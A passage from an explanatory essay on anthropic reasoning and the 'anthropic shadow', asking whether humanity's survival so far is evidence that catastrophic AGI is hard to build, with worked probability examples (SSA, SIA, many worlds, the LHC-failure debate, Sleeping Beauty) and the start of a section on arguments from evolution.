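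An example shows how both of these can be right. Suppose that Jack's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which life survived. He is deciding whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11. Under either hypothesis, life has a 1/10 chance of surviving an eruption.

| What happened | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Which hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
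| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Life survives and there was one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |
| For comparison, a coin lands heads once in 11 tosses | 0.54% | 39% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Someone who takes survival for granted and looks only at the frequency will see evidence for the higher chance, by 3.9 to 1. But survival was 281 times as probable on the lower chance. Together, the frequency and the survival favour the lower chance by 72 to 1, which is what Jacob would conclude from his coin. A longer record makes both effects stronger and does not change the result.

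Thomas describes the mistake as a form of base-rate neglect, which means judging a hypothesis by new evidence without considering how probable it already was. Suppose fewer than 1% of people with a certain disease test negative for it. A negative result is then strong evidence that Jones is healthy. But if Jones was almost certain to have the disease before the test, he may well have it despite the result. Similarly, the frequency of 1/11 is evidence for a higher chance, but Jack should already have been confident that the chance was very low, because he is alive.

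*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already defined an overconfidence parameter of this kind and called inferences from the past "rather useless" when the parameter is very large. By the same reasoning, even a very large value gives survivors no reason to correct their estimates.

Toby Crisford reached the same conclusion in *against anthropic shadow*, a forum post published before Thomas's paper. He imagines that a catastrophe might change the colour of the sky. People whose sky has not changed have a reason to think catastrophes less likely, and also a reason to think them more likely than their historical record indicates. Crisford's calculation shows that the two reasons cancel exactly, so these people can ignore the sky and rely on the record.

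If AGI would be catastrophic, (B) favours neither Easy AGI nor Hard AGI, because given that humanity has survived, the number of past catastrophes is zero under both. All the evidence comes from (A), which favours Hard AGI by 13 to 1.

### The age of our species

The same disagreement arises over what we can infer from how long humans have existed. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the risk from natural causes using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the rate of extinction is a constant μ per year, a species survives for t years with probability e^(−μt). At a rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year, surviving for 200,000 years is a million times less probable than at a rate of 1 in 100 million. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

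Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then worried about selection effects. Humans may need a long time to develop the language, writing and science required to study their own past. If so, anyone who studied it would find a long record, however dangerous the world was. To correct for this, the researchers calculated the probability of a 200,000-year record given that humans reached the scientific stage.

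The size of the correction depends on how that stage comes about. In the most extreme of their four models, reaching it always takes a fixed time. If that time is the full 200,000 years, everyone who reaches the stage has a record at least that long, so the record is uninformative. They found this model implausible because it gives humans no chance of reaching the stage sooner. In a model where the transition can happen by chance in any year, the correction raises their strictest limit by a factor of only about 1.2.

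The correction is small because survivors in a very dangerous world would mostly be those who developed quickly. Suppose humans typically die out after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million years to appear. The few who reach science will usually have taken only about 1,000 years. A survival record of 200,000 years would still be very surprising in such a world.

Thomas argues that no correction is needed, even in the extreme model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the fact that humans reached the scientific stage as background. But if reaching it takes 200,000 years, then the fact that humans did so is strong evidence that the extinction rate is low. What we know is that humans have survived for 200,000 years and reached the stage within that time. The probability of this is

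Pr(reaching the stage by now, if humans survive) × e^(−μt)

The first factor does not depend on μ, so it cancels when we compare one extinction rate with another, and the original limits stand. Thomas makes a similar point about Tegmark and Bostrom, who avoided relying on our survival by using the date when the Earth formed. If they had used the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, they could have set a lower limit of 4.5 billion years on the average time between vacuum decays, instead of 2.5 billion, with the same confidence.

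Even if Thomas is wrong about this, the correction would not support the no-evidence view of AGI. It discounts only the time humans took to become able to study their own record, and they could already do that when AI research began. So it discounts none of the 50 years, and survival still has a probability of 7.7% under Easy AGI. The no-evidence view requires treating people's existence *this year* as background, which is a stronger assumption than that they became observers at some point.

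### When a catastrophe changes how many people exist

The step from Barking Dog to The Martians relies on the premise that your confidence in an event should match its chance, if you know the chance. The philosopher David Lewis called this the Principal Principle. It is hard to doubt when you are about to toss a fair coin, but it becomes controversial when the result affects how many people exist.

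Suppose a fair coin decides whether the world contains 10 people or 100. Jacob knows this but doesn't yet know which person he is. Then he learns that he is Jacob. This had a probability of 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one, so it favours the small world by a factor of 10. His confidence in the small world therefore cannot match the coin's 50% chance both before and after he learns who he is. If it was 50% before, it should be 91% after, and for it to be 50% after, it should have been 9% before.

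Thomas thinks that Jacob should match it afterwards, once he knows who he is, as people do whenever they actually toss coins. Total ignorance of who you are is so bizarre that we should not mind strange conclusions about it. Thomas thinks it would be unfortunate if we could not reason about a coin without first working out how the toss might affect the size of the future population.

*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) defends this choice using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, loses her memory of that day, and wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

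There are three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, she would know the day whichever way the coin landed, so she should match the coin's chance and be 50% confident in heads. So heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday must have been equally likely before she learned this. If she instead learned only that tails-and-Monday was false, she would again know the day given either result, because heads would mean Monday and tails would mean Tuesday. By the same reasoning, heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday were equally likely. Each of the three must therefore have a probability of 1/3.

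"Halfers" think Beauty should instead be 50% confident in heads when she wakes, and they are among the people most likely to reject Thomas's premise. If Beauty follows Bayes's rule when she learns that it is Monday, her confidence in heads rises to 2/3, even though the coin is fair and she knows what day it is. Some halfers keep it at 1/2, which violates Bayes's rule. Thomas claims that the halfer position is much harder to fit with general rules about chance and updating, without claiming to have refuted every version of it.

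Defenders of the doomsday argument also have reason to reject the premise. In Thomas's example, there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people have lived, and a 50% chance that it lasts until 100 quadrillion have lived. You then learn that you are the 70 billionth person. If you were 50% confident of early extinction before learning this, you must now favour it by a million to one, even though you know its chance was 50%. Thomas thinks you should be 50% confident of early extinction after you learn your position.

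His view also has unwelcome consequences. Before learning your place in the sequence, you would have had to favour the long future by a million to one. Thomas accepts this, since you would have been in the bizarre state of knowing almost nothing about where you were. Now suppose the larger population consists of a million distant copies of the smaller one. You could not learn which copy you are by any ordinary observation, so even with full knowledge of your surroundings you would have to be almost certain that the larger population exists. Thomas accepts this too, but calls it the least satisfying aspect of his theory. He points out that it does not change the probabilities of ordinary coin tosses, provided the expected number of your duplicates does not depend on how the coin lands.

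Gallow (2023), in *Two-dimensional de se Chance Deference*, proposes a related principle for people who have lost track of the time. Thomas cites him as defending a similar view in a different way.

### Replies to Thomas

Thomas's paper is still a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and neither a journal version nor a scholarly reply from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared. The most detailed responses are comments on the Effective Altruism Forum from September and October 2024. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues that the reasoning used for observers applies to anything subject to uncertain selection. This is partly in line with Thomas's approach, though the paper is not a reply to him.

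In a comment on Thomas's paper, Trammell checked whether people who reject the disputed premise could still believe in the anthropic shadow. In the simplest example, the world lasts for at most two years, and the risk of destruction at the end of the first is either 1/2 or 1/10. You start out 50% confident in each and find yourself alive in the second year. By ordinary updating, your confidence in the higher risk should fall to 5/14, or about 36%. Trammell shows that SSA and SIA give this answer too, although they disagree about the doomsday argument.

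To keep your confidence at 50%, you would need a rule that first picks a year at random and then picks a world in which somebody is alive in that year. Trammell doubted that anyone endorses such a rule. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, suggested that it amounts to SSA with a reference class that changes over time and contains only people at the same stage of history. Both agreed that Ćirković and colleagues had not argued for such a reference class. So anyone who holds the no-evidence view has to defend an unusual principle, as well as point out that only survivors can ask the question.

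The writer Scott Alexander raised a different doubt. Most planets probably cannot support life, yet we are not surprised to live on one that can, because we could not have lived anywhere else. He asked why selection should explain this luck but not affect our estimates of disaster. Trammell answered that the two cases are consistent, because the Earth's long record is evidence that the Earth is hospitable but not that other planets are.

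This is a good answer for risks that vary from planet to planet, such as volcanoes. It helps less with AGI, because whatever makes AGI easy to build here would presumably make it easy everywhere. Finnveden showed that if two planets share the same unknown risk, SSA still gives a substantial fall, though slightly smaller than SIA's, to 38.5% instead of 35.7% in a version of Trammell's example.

The most instructive objection came from Will Howard, who later withdrew it. In his game, Jack repeatedly draws a ball from a jar, replacing it each time, and loses at once if it is red. After many rounds, the game master offers him a choice between drawing once more and taking a fixed 10% risk of losing. Jack can reach this choice only if he has seen no red balls. If he treats that as ordinary evidence, he will always draw again, even if the jar is dangerous. Jill plays a version where red balls in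 the earlier rounds do not count against her, so the balls she has seen will usually be a good guide to how dangerous the jar is. Howard concluded that Jack should keep his original estimate of the danger, while Jill should update hers.

He changed his mind after thinking about how many players survive and writing a simulation. Suppose that 1,000 players draw from jars where 20% of the balls are red, and another 1,000 from jars where 1% are red. After 20 rounds, about 12 players are left in the first group and 818 in the second. If all 830 draw again, about 11 will lose, compared with 83 if they all take the fixed risk. The 12 who draw again from dangerous jars are making a mistake, and they can't tell from what they have seen. But a player who knows only that he has survived is very unlikely to be one of them.

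The same is true of AGI. Out of 1,000 worlds where Easy AGI is true and 1,000 where Hard AGI is true, people would be alive after 50 years in about 77 of the first group and all of the second. The survivors in those 77 worlds would wrongly conclude that AGI is probably hard. Those worlds are 7.1% of the surviving worlds, so by the ordinary calculation we should be 7.1% confident that we live in one of them.

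### When survival is weak evidence

Even if our survival counts as ordinary evidence, it is only weak evidence against a recent risk, and a realistic version of Easy AGI would put most of the risk in recent years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues extend their model to an extinction rate that changes over time. They find that surviving for a given period limits only the average rate over that period. For AGI, this means we cannot use survival to distinguish a risk of 1% in each of 50 years from a risk of zero for 45 years followed by 9.6% a year for five, because humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving either. But if the latest rate continues, next year's risk is almost ten times as high in the second case.

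The table shows how much the timing matters. Each row compares Hard AGI with a version of Easy AGI in which the risk has now reached 5% a year, starting from even odds between the two. The last column gives the overall chance of a catastrophe next year, assuming the risk under Easy AGI stays at 5%.

| Yearly risk under Easy AGI | Chance of surviving the 50 years | Confidence in Easy AGI afterwards | Chance of a catastrophe next year |
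|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every year | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.36% |
| Rising steadily from 0.1% to 5% | 27% | 21% | 1.1% |
| Zero for 45 years, then 5% for five | 77.4% | 44% | 2.2% |
| Doubling every two years, up to 5% | 84% | 46% | 2.3% |

On the no-evidence view, the figures in the last two columns would be 50% and 2.5% in every row. So the dispute matters a great deal to someone who thinks AGI could have been built at any time since the 1970s, and very little to someone who thinks it became possible five years ago.

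A recent risk also takes a long time to rule out. At a risk of 5% a year, each year without a catastrophe reduces the odds on Easy AGI by only a twentieth. Starting from even odds, it takes about 14 years for the odds to halve and 43 years for confidence in Easy AGI to drop below 10%.

Survival is no evidence against a risk that has not begun. If AGI will become easy to build only in ten years, humanity was certain to get this far without a catastrophic one, just as it was if AGI is hard to build. For this reason, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply their limits only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. They explicitly exclude nuclear weapons and man-made climate change, and warn against dismissing the risks that future technologies, including AGI, could bring.

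## Whether many worlds change the answer

If every possible course of events happens in some Everett branch, people survive somewhere even under Easy AGI. Everyone would be dead in most branches, and the survivors in the rest would see a history in which AI kept falling short of AGI. Defenders of the no-evidence view can then say that someone was bound to survive and see a history without a catastrophe.

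### AI winters as dying branches

AI research has gone through several "AI winters", periods when results disappointed and funders withdrew. A character in Leake's dialogue suggests that during each winter, somebody in many branches may have found the missing idea and built an AI that killed everyone. People in the branches where nobody found it would remember only a few years of little progress. A second character doubts that most branches are dead yet, and the first replies that we couldn't have known about the dead ones, however many there are.

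She thinks the same of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She thinks we see them because they are about as impressive as an AI can get without killing everyone, so it is a mistake to treat them as the natural form of powerful AI. She also warns that refusing to think about selection effects doesn't avoid the question, because leaving your beliefs unchanged is itself a position on what survival shows.

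Survivors may be able to estimate how many dead branches there are, even though nobody can observe one. Their estimate depends on how they reason about their own existence.

### One world

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies SSA and SIA to the cold war to test the no-evidence view. Its author had expected SSA to support the view in a single world but found, as Trammell did, that neither rule supports it.

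In the example, a cold war has a 99% chance of causing extinction if the underlying nuclear risk is high, and a 10% chance if it is low. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Under both rules, finding that you live after the war favours the low risk by 90 to 1, so confidence in the high risk falls to 1.1%. The rules differ only in their starting confidence in the high risk, which is 50% under SSA but 43.6% under SIA, because high-risk worlds contain fewer people on average.

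The same method works for AGI. Suppose that equal numbers of people live in two periods, one before the 50 risky years and one after them. Starting from even odds, there are three possible worlds:

- Easy AGI is true and humanity dies out (46.2%).
- Easy AGI is true and humanity survives (3.8%).
- Hard AGI is true and humanity survives (50%).

You live in the later period, so you can't be in the world where humanity died out. The two remaining worlds have the same population, and half the people in each live in the later period, so SSA doesn't change their relative probabilities. SIA doesn't either, because it multiplies both by the same number of people. Easy AGI has 3.8 of the remaining 53.8 percentage points, so its probability is now 7.1%.

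A smaller reference class makes no difference. If you count only people alive now, everyone in the class shares your position in both surviving worlds, and the dead world still doesn't affect the calculation because it contains nobody in the class.

SSA and SIA agree here only because the surviving worlds have equal populations. Suppose instead that under Hard AGI ten times as many people were still to come as had ever lived, and under Easy AGI almost none were. SSA with all humans in the reference class would then give Easy AGI a probability of about 46%, because our early position would be surprising under Hard AGI. This is the doomsday argument again, and it does not depend on whether anyone could have observed a catastrophe. The calculations below leave out future people to isolate the effect of survival.

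### Many branches

With branching, the dead and surviving histories are both real, so your existence no longer rules one out. To apply either rule, you have to count people across branches, usually by assuming that each person counts in proportion to their branch's weight. A person in a branch with a weight of 0.2 then counts twice as much as a person in a branch with a weight of 0.1. In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin call this weight an observer's "measure" and say that, of two identical observers, you are more likely to be the one with more measure.

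This assumption is disputable but hard to do without. If you ignored weight and asked only whether some observer sees what you see, the answer would nearly always be yes, because every possible result of a quantum experiment occurs in some branch. No experiment could then count against a theory.

Under SIA, you compare the number of people in your situation on each hypothesis. On Easy AGI, people survive in branches with a total weight of 0.077, and on Hard AGI they survive in all branches, which have a total weight of 1. If you start from even odds, your confidence in Easy AGI falls to 0.077/1.077, or 7.1%, the same as in a single world.

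SSA instead uses the share of the reference class that is in your situation. If the class contains only people alive now, that share is 100% under both hypotheses, because everyone in it looks back on 50 years of survival. Confidence in Easy AGI therefore stays at 50%.

If the class covers both periods, the people in the earlier one have a weight of 1 under either hypothesis, because the risk has not yet begun. The people in the later period have a weight of 0.077 under Easy AGI, so they make up 7.1% of the class, compared with half under Hard AGI. Being in the later period therefore favours Hard AGI by 7 to 1, and confidence in Easy AGI falls to 12.5%.

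| Rule | Easy AGI in a single world | Easy AGI with many branches |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| SSA, counting only people alive now | 7.1% | 50% |
| SSA, counting two equally populated periods | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The last figure depends on how many people from the earlier period you count. It would be 7.7% if that period had ten times as many people as the later one, and 32% if it had a tenth as many. So SSA comes close to the ordinary calculation when the reference class reaches far into the past.

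Under these rules, the no-evidence view holds only with both many worlds and SSA with a narrow reference class. SIA still gives 7.1% with many worlds, and so does SSA with the narrow class in a single world. Many planets that all face the same risk would have the same effect as many branches.

Commenters on *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* found the same pattern in the Cold War example. They imagined 100 planets, with war destroying 99 of them if the risk is high and 10 if it is low. People living after the war are then 1 in 101 of all observers if the risk is high and 90 in 190 if it is low, which puts the probability that the risk is high at about 2%. If the reference class contains only people who live after the invention of nuclear weapons, SSA gives no update.

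One commenter called this an odd choice of class, because it also removes the doomsday argument, which SSA is supposed to imply, and because people who chose it would still learn from later cold wars. The same oddity arises for AGI. If you count only people who live from today onwards, surviving the last 50 years tells you nothing, but surviving the next 50 will be strong evidence, even if the risk is the same throughout. The moving class that Finnveden described avoids this, but it also means you can never learn anything from survival.

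Leake's character compares humanity to someone who has survived 20 rounds of quantum Russian roulette, in which a quantum event decides whether the gun fires. She thinks this player would be wrong to conclude that the gun is broken, since the player may just be in a low-weight branch where the gun still works. If a working gun fires one time in six, the player survives all 20 rounds in branches with a total weight of 2.6%. By the ordinary calculation, a player who began 1% confident that the gun was broken should now be 28% confident.

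SSA gives the same answer even if it counts only people alive now, because nearly all of those people are bystanders who exist whether or not the gun works. A surviving player makes up about 38 times as large a share of the class if the gun is broken. The answer would stay at 1% only if the class contained nobody but surviving versions of the player. Unlike the gun, AGI leaves no human bystanders. If the class included aliens who had not yet invented computers, they would be bystanders, and SSA would again move towards 7.1%.

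*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* uses many worlds to argue that surviving the nuclear age is not evidence that the nuclear age is stable. Some people think the laws of physics suit life so well that God must have designed them, and critics answer that if there are many universes, some were bound to suit life. The post applies the critics' answer to alternate Earths. But a universe with unsuitable laws never contains anybody, whereas every Earth that nuclear war destroyed had people on it beforehand. Once we count those people under SSA, survival is evidence of stability again.

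### How many collider failures?

In September 2008, a mechanical failure damaged the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, and put it out of action for more than a year. Some people had worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and commenters joked that we could only see it fail, because otherwise we would be dead. In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how many failures, such as ten or fifty, it would take before you began to consider that explanation seriously.

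He modelled the question on a probability exercise in which you ask yourself how many heads in a row would convince you that a coin was fixed. From your answer, you can work out how unlikely you thought a fixed coin was to begin with.

A commenter named Z. M. Davis calculated that 13 failures should make you think the collider is probably deadly. The calculation assumes that the odds against this are a billion to one and that a safe collider fails one time in five. If the collider is deadly, anyone still alive will find that it has failed. Each failure therefore seems five times as probable if the collider is deadly, and 5^13 is about 1.2 billion. Anders Sandberg, who allowed for some chance of foul play, put the number of failures needed at about 30.

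Another commenter, simon, argued that no number of failures should change how likely we think it is that the collider is deadly. A magnet breaks for reasons unrelated to what would have happened if it had worked, so a deadly collider fails one time in five, just as a safe one does. Our survival rules out a deadly collider that works, but after a failure we are comparing a deadly collider that failed with a safe one that failed, and the odds between those two are still a billion to one. Davis had treated survival as given before comparing the hypotheses. Whether to do so also accounts for the difference between 50% and 7.1% in the case of AGI.

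The rules in the table explain why they disagreed. With many branches and a class that contains only people alive now, Davis is right, because all of those people see failures if the collider is deadly and few do if it is safe. Under SIA, or in a single world, simon is right. SSA with two equally populated periods favours the deadly collider by a factor of less than two, however many failures there are. If the collider is deadly, survivors are more likely to see each extra failure, but there are also fewer survivors, so almost everyone in the class lives before the trials. Thirteen failures would leave odds of about half a billion to one against the collider being deadly.

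Yudkowsky admitted in the comments that he had been using SSA without SIA. He said he knew this was wrong but had no better approach. The economist Robin Hanson said that simon and another commenter, Benya Fallenstein, had persuaded him.

Anyone who accepts the no-evidence view because of many worlds and the narrow class should therefore also accept that enough broken magnets would show that the collider destroys worlds. The two cases differ because a safe collider would normally work, so repeated failures would be surprising if it were safe. Under Hard AGI, people would fail to build AGI anyway, so its absence is no more surprising than it is to survivors under Easy AGI. This is why the narrow class leaves Easy AGI at 50% instead of raising it.

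In practice, repeated collider failures would point to other explanations first. One commenter thought it more likely that a secret group was sabotaging the collider to save the world than that the collider was dangerous. Another pointed out that the design might be too flawed ever to work, which would predict every failure just as well as the anthropic explanation. *[SEQ RERUN] How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* gives an example of better evidence, in which you toss a coin a million times, carefully prevent anything that could bias it, and still see only heads. You might then wonder whether tails triggers a gun, and would have good reason to stop tossing.

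In replies to critics, *Anthropically Blind* draws a different lesson from such a run. It argues that a very long series of failures would be evidence for an "anthropic angel", some mechanism that prevents the collider from running, such as Superman secretly sabotaging it. If such a mechanism exists, it would presumably keep working, so you would have less to fear from the next attempt than if you had survived by luck.

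### The prisoners

Fallenstein explained the mistake about the collider with an analogy. You are one of 10,000 prisoners. Every morning, the guards choose nine tenths of the remaining prisoners at random and take them away. Some prisoners think the guards free the people they take, and others think the guards shoot them. After the fourth morning, you are the only one left.

You can't tell from being the last prisoner whether the guards shot or freed the others, because your chance of being the last one was 1 in 10,000 either way. It would be a mistake to conclude that the guards are killers just because everyone still alive would be in the prison if they had shot the others, whereas you would be the only one of 10,000 living people still inside if they had freed them.

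Fallenstein also used the prison to compare many worlds with one. Many worlds are like a crowded prison, where somebody has to be last, so being last gives you no reason to doubt that the guards choose at random. A single world is like a prison where you were the only prisoner all along. Each morning, the guards roll a ten-sided die and send you away unless it lands on one particular side. If you are still there after four rolls, you should suspect that the die is loaded.

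This doesn't support the no-evidence view, even if many worlds is true, because the guards in the crowded prison leave exactly one prisoner whether or not they choose at random, while Easy AGI and Hard AGI leave very different numbers of survivors. Suppose instead that you can't see the other prisoners, and you want to know whether the guards take nine tenths of them each morning or nobody. If they take nine tenths, your chance of still being in your cell after four mornings is 1 in 10,000, even if the crowd is so large that somebody is certain to remain. If they take nobody, you are certain to still be there. Finding yourself in your cell therefore favours "nobody" by 10,000 to 1, no matter how many prisoners there were.

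Defenders of the narrow class have to reject this last step and say that you could not have been one of the people the guards took away, because you were only ever a random member of the group that remained. Fallenstein's first example makes this hard to believe. If you reason as a random member of the group still alive, you will conclude that the guards shot 9,999 people, without having seen or heard anything to suggest it.

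### Accidents or a tendency

If many worlds is true and we accept the narrow class, what should survivors expect to see? In response to Yudkowsky's question, a commenter named steven objected that if the collider were deadly, we should expect to live in a world where people generally tended not to build such machines, rather than one where they built it and a series of freak accidents stopped it.

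Another commenter, Caledonian, answered that the branches with freak accidents also contain people, who see those accidents however improbable they are, just as someone who wins the lottery eventually has to accept that it happened. This is correct, but it doesn't tell us what a typical survivor sees. Suppose that people never build a collider in branches with 1% of the total weight, and that in the rest they try to run a deadly one ten times, with a one in five chance that it fails each time. The probability of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 10 million. Survivors in branches without a collider would then outnumber survivors who saw ten failures by about 100,000 to 1.

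It is uncertain how common such worlds are. One participant thought that people would build a collider sooner or later in nearly every branch, unless human psychology varied a great deal between branches. Another replied that modern science might easily have developed much later, and that even small cultural changes could have stopped governments from spending so much on a particle accelerator. But the objection only requires worlds without a collider to be more common than worlds with long runs of lucky accidents.

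The same reasoning applied to AGI shows that survivors can learn something even under the rule most favourable to the no-evidence view. Suppose that in a tenth of the branches, by weight, people neglect AI research and face no risk. In the other nine tenths they pursue it seriously, and under Easy AGI they face the usual 5% annual risk for 50 years. Under Easy AGI, everyone in the first group survives but only 7.7% of people in the second do, so 41% of survivors live in a world that pursued AI seriously, compared with 90% under Hard AGI.

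With many branches and the narrow class, being alive and seeing that people have worked hard on AI favours Hard AGI by 2.2 to 1, so your confidence in Easy AGI should fall from 50% to 31%. You can't observe the branches where everyone died, but you can still see whether your branch is the kind where survivors would usually find themselves if AGI were easy.

Leake's story about AI winters therefore depends on winters being a common way to survive, as well as on our not knowing about branches where everyone died. A character in the dialogue offers a more plausible route, in which researchers make progress by scaling up crude methods and nobody publishes the insight that would turn the results into a lethal agent. This route requires fewer separate accidents, and *Anthropically Blind* notes that there are more survivors where fewer things need to go right. But Hard AGI can explain the same history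 without any luck.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* reports a related problem that Michael Vassar raised about nuclear war. A nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. So if the risk of war were high, most people who lived after the invention of nuclear weapons would have a nuclear war in their past. Selection can't explain why we don't have one in ours, because people would still have been around to remember it.

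### The same difficulty everywhere

Branches differ in the path of discovery, such as who has an idea, which project gets money, and whether a crucial experiment works. The amount of computation or insight an AGI requires is presumably the same in all of them, since it depends on mathematics and on the laws of physics that the branches share. So under Easy AGI, survivors live in branches where AGI is just as easy to build but nobody has yet found out how, though someone could tomorrow.

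The narrow class also gives the 50% in the table only because Easy AGI is true everywhere or nowhere. Nick Tarleton, another participant in the collider discussion, noted that the argument changes if the collider's danger is fixed across all of reality. If reality instead contained equal proportions of regions where AGI was easy and regions where it was hard, 7.1% of survivors would live in the easy ones, and SSA would agree with SIA even with the narrow class.

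The same point limits how much many worlds can change the answer. The calculations assumed that the 5% yearly risk came entirely from quantum events. But some of our uncertainty about when people would build an AGI may concern facts that were already settled in 1976 and are the same in every branch that has split off since. For example, a popular line of research may have been bound to succeed quickly or bound to fail. If it was bound to succeed and to kill everyone, no branch would survive, and the single-world column would apply.

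Miller and Turchin use a thought experiment to separate facts of this kind from luck that varies between branches. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of π, which you don't know. While you sleep, a quantum device tosses seven coins, and you die without waking unless your guess was right or all seven coins land heads. The digit is the same in every branch, like the difficulty of AGI, and only the coin tosses vary.

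Your guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. On the ordinary calculation, your chance of waking up is about 10.7%, and if you do, you should be 93% confident that you guessed correctly. SIA gives the same answer. If there are many branches and your reference class contains only your surviving selves, your confidence stays at 10%, because some version of you wakes up whatever the digit is.

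The paradox that Miller and Turchin find here arises only if you are certain in advance that you will survive. If you know that you will wake up and be 93% confident in your guess, it seems that you should already be 93% confident before you go to sleep, which is absurd because you picked the digit at random. There is no paradox on the ordinary calculation, because you expect to die and should become more confident only if you find that you haven't.

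### Why past luck does not protect anyone

The belief that you are certain to survive comes from quantum immortality, the idea that you should always expect to find yourself alive because some branch will always contain a living version of you. The no-evidence view does not imply that you will survive. Under Easy AGI, 5% of the branch weight that still contains people today will contain nobody a year from now, however those people interpret their history. The last prisoner in Fallenstein's prison may find it unsurprising that somebody is left, but if the guards roll their ten-sided die on the fifth morning, that prisoner still has a 90% chance of being taken away.

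In Leake's dialogue, the youngest of the group hopes that quantum immortality will save them. Another character makes the same distinction, telling him that it "explains how you got here, but doesn't help you save the future".

Yudkowsky ended his post by asking whether, after 100 failures, you would keep the collider ready and fire it only after a disaster such as nuclear terrorism. If it destroyed the world, the only people left would be in branches where no disaster had happened. A commenter called Yvain explained why this would achieve nothing. If terrorists attacked in one branch out of ten, firing the collider there would kill everyone in that branch and leave the people in the other nine no better off. A larger proportion of the survivors would live in peace, but only because everyone in the attacked branch had been killed.

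A participant in the discussion of *Anthropically Blind* imagined spending an hour in a box that kills its occupant when a radioactive atom decays. The atom has a half-life of one minute, so the chance of surviving is about one in a billion billion. The participant thought a survivor could accept this outcome as ordinary quantum mechanics. Another replied that physicists outside the box would find the survival so improbable that they would reject quantum mechanics, or at least the claim that both the theory and the account of what happened are true. Once the survivor and the physicists had compared notes, they would seem to have no reason to still disagree.

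Some people go further than quantum immortality and claim that future events can protect us now. According to Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, the physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proposed that signals from the future might make apparently random events combine to keep the collider switched off. They suggested testing this with a game of chance. CERN could, for example, agree to restrict the collider if it drew the only spade from a deck that also held 100 million hearts. In their theory, the future influences the draw itself, whereas ordinary selection effects only determine who is left to see the result.

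Miller and Turchin use "future anthropic shadow" to mean that you might find signs today of whatever will save you from a later catastrophe. Their example is a war over Taiwan, which could slow down AI because much of the world's chip manufacturing takes place there. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, akarlin (2025) extends this idea to argue that if AGI is close, dangerous and hard to control, we should seriously expect a disaster by the early 2030s that sets AI back by years or decades without killing everyone. The most likely candidates, in akarlin's view, are a war between the United States and China or an act of bioterrorism involving AI.

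The essay relies on a version of SSA that treats your present moment of experience as a random draw from all past, present and future moments of experience. Histories in which humanity survives contain far more of these moments, so, according to the essay, we probably live in one of them. It assumes for the sake of argument that this kind of reasoning is valid.

But we also know what year it is, which the argument leaves out. akarlin cites a forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus that gives a 13% chance of a US–China war before 2035. If that is the weight of the future branches in which the war happens, then 13% of the weight of people alive today leads to a war. The number of people who live in those branches afterwards doesn't matter, because later generations don't add observers to the present. In a single world, SSA would count against a large future, because a large future would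 make our early position less probable. SIA would cancel that effect and return the probability to 13%.

Miller and Turchin partly recognize this difficulty, conceding that they have not proved that such a shadow exists because it is unclear how an observer's measure could "move back in time". Turchin suggests that selection might apply to whole histories, so that you are more likely to be on a path with more observers in its future. He compares this to a Sleeping Beauty who adjusts her beliefs because tails involves more awakenings, but doesn't adjust them again when she learns that it is Monday. Because we know the date, however, we have to make that second adjustment.

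In the comments on akarlin's essay, Turchin added that even if the method worked, a five-year delay would be far too short. People would have to live at roughly our present level of technology for about 1,000 years before the observers after the war sufficiently outnumbered those before it. He imagined a world in which constant drone attacks prevented anyone from running large computing centres. Another commenter, Ape in the coat, objected to the whole approach, comparing it to a belief that the psychic power of the soul protects civilisation from extinction.

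The essay has one possible answer to the problem of the date, which is that future people might run detailed simulations of their ancestors. Histories in which humanity survives would then contain more observers who believe they live in the 2020s, so knowing the date would no longer cancel the advantage of a large future. But the prediction would depend on whether anyone ever runs such simulations, and it would give people alive today little assurance of their own survival. akarlin accepts that many or even most of them could die in a history that humanity survives, because later generations could remember or simulate the dead as well.

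## Shulman and Bostrom on what human evolution shows about AI

Selection by survival could make AGI look harder than it is, because a catastrophic AGI would leave nobody to look back on it. A second selection effect could make AGI look easier than it is. Only planets where evolution produced intelligent life have anyone on them to consider how hard that was, so intelligence could look easy to produce even if it almost never arises. This weakens the inference, which people sometimes make, that AGI must be achievable because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

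The two effects distort different records, one of a few decades of research and the other of billions of years of natural selection, so we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Moravec, Chalmers and the argument from evolution

Moravec (1976), a roboticist then at Stanford, claimed in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that if something has evolved, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly hard. He compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes people had far surpassed these animals. He thought intelligence had also evolved more than once, in animals as distant from each other as octopuses and crows. He concluded that people should be confident of building it in about the time other technologies had taken.

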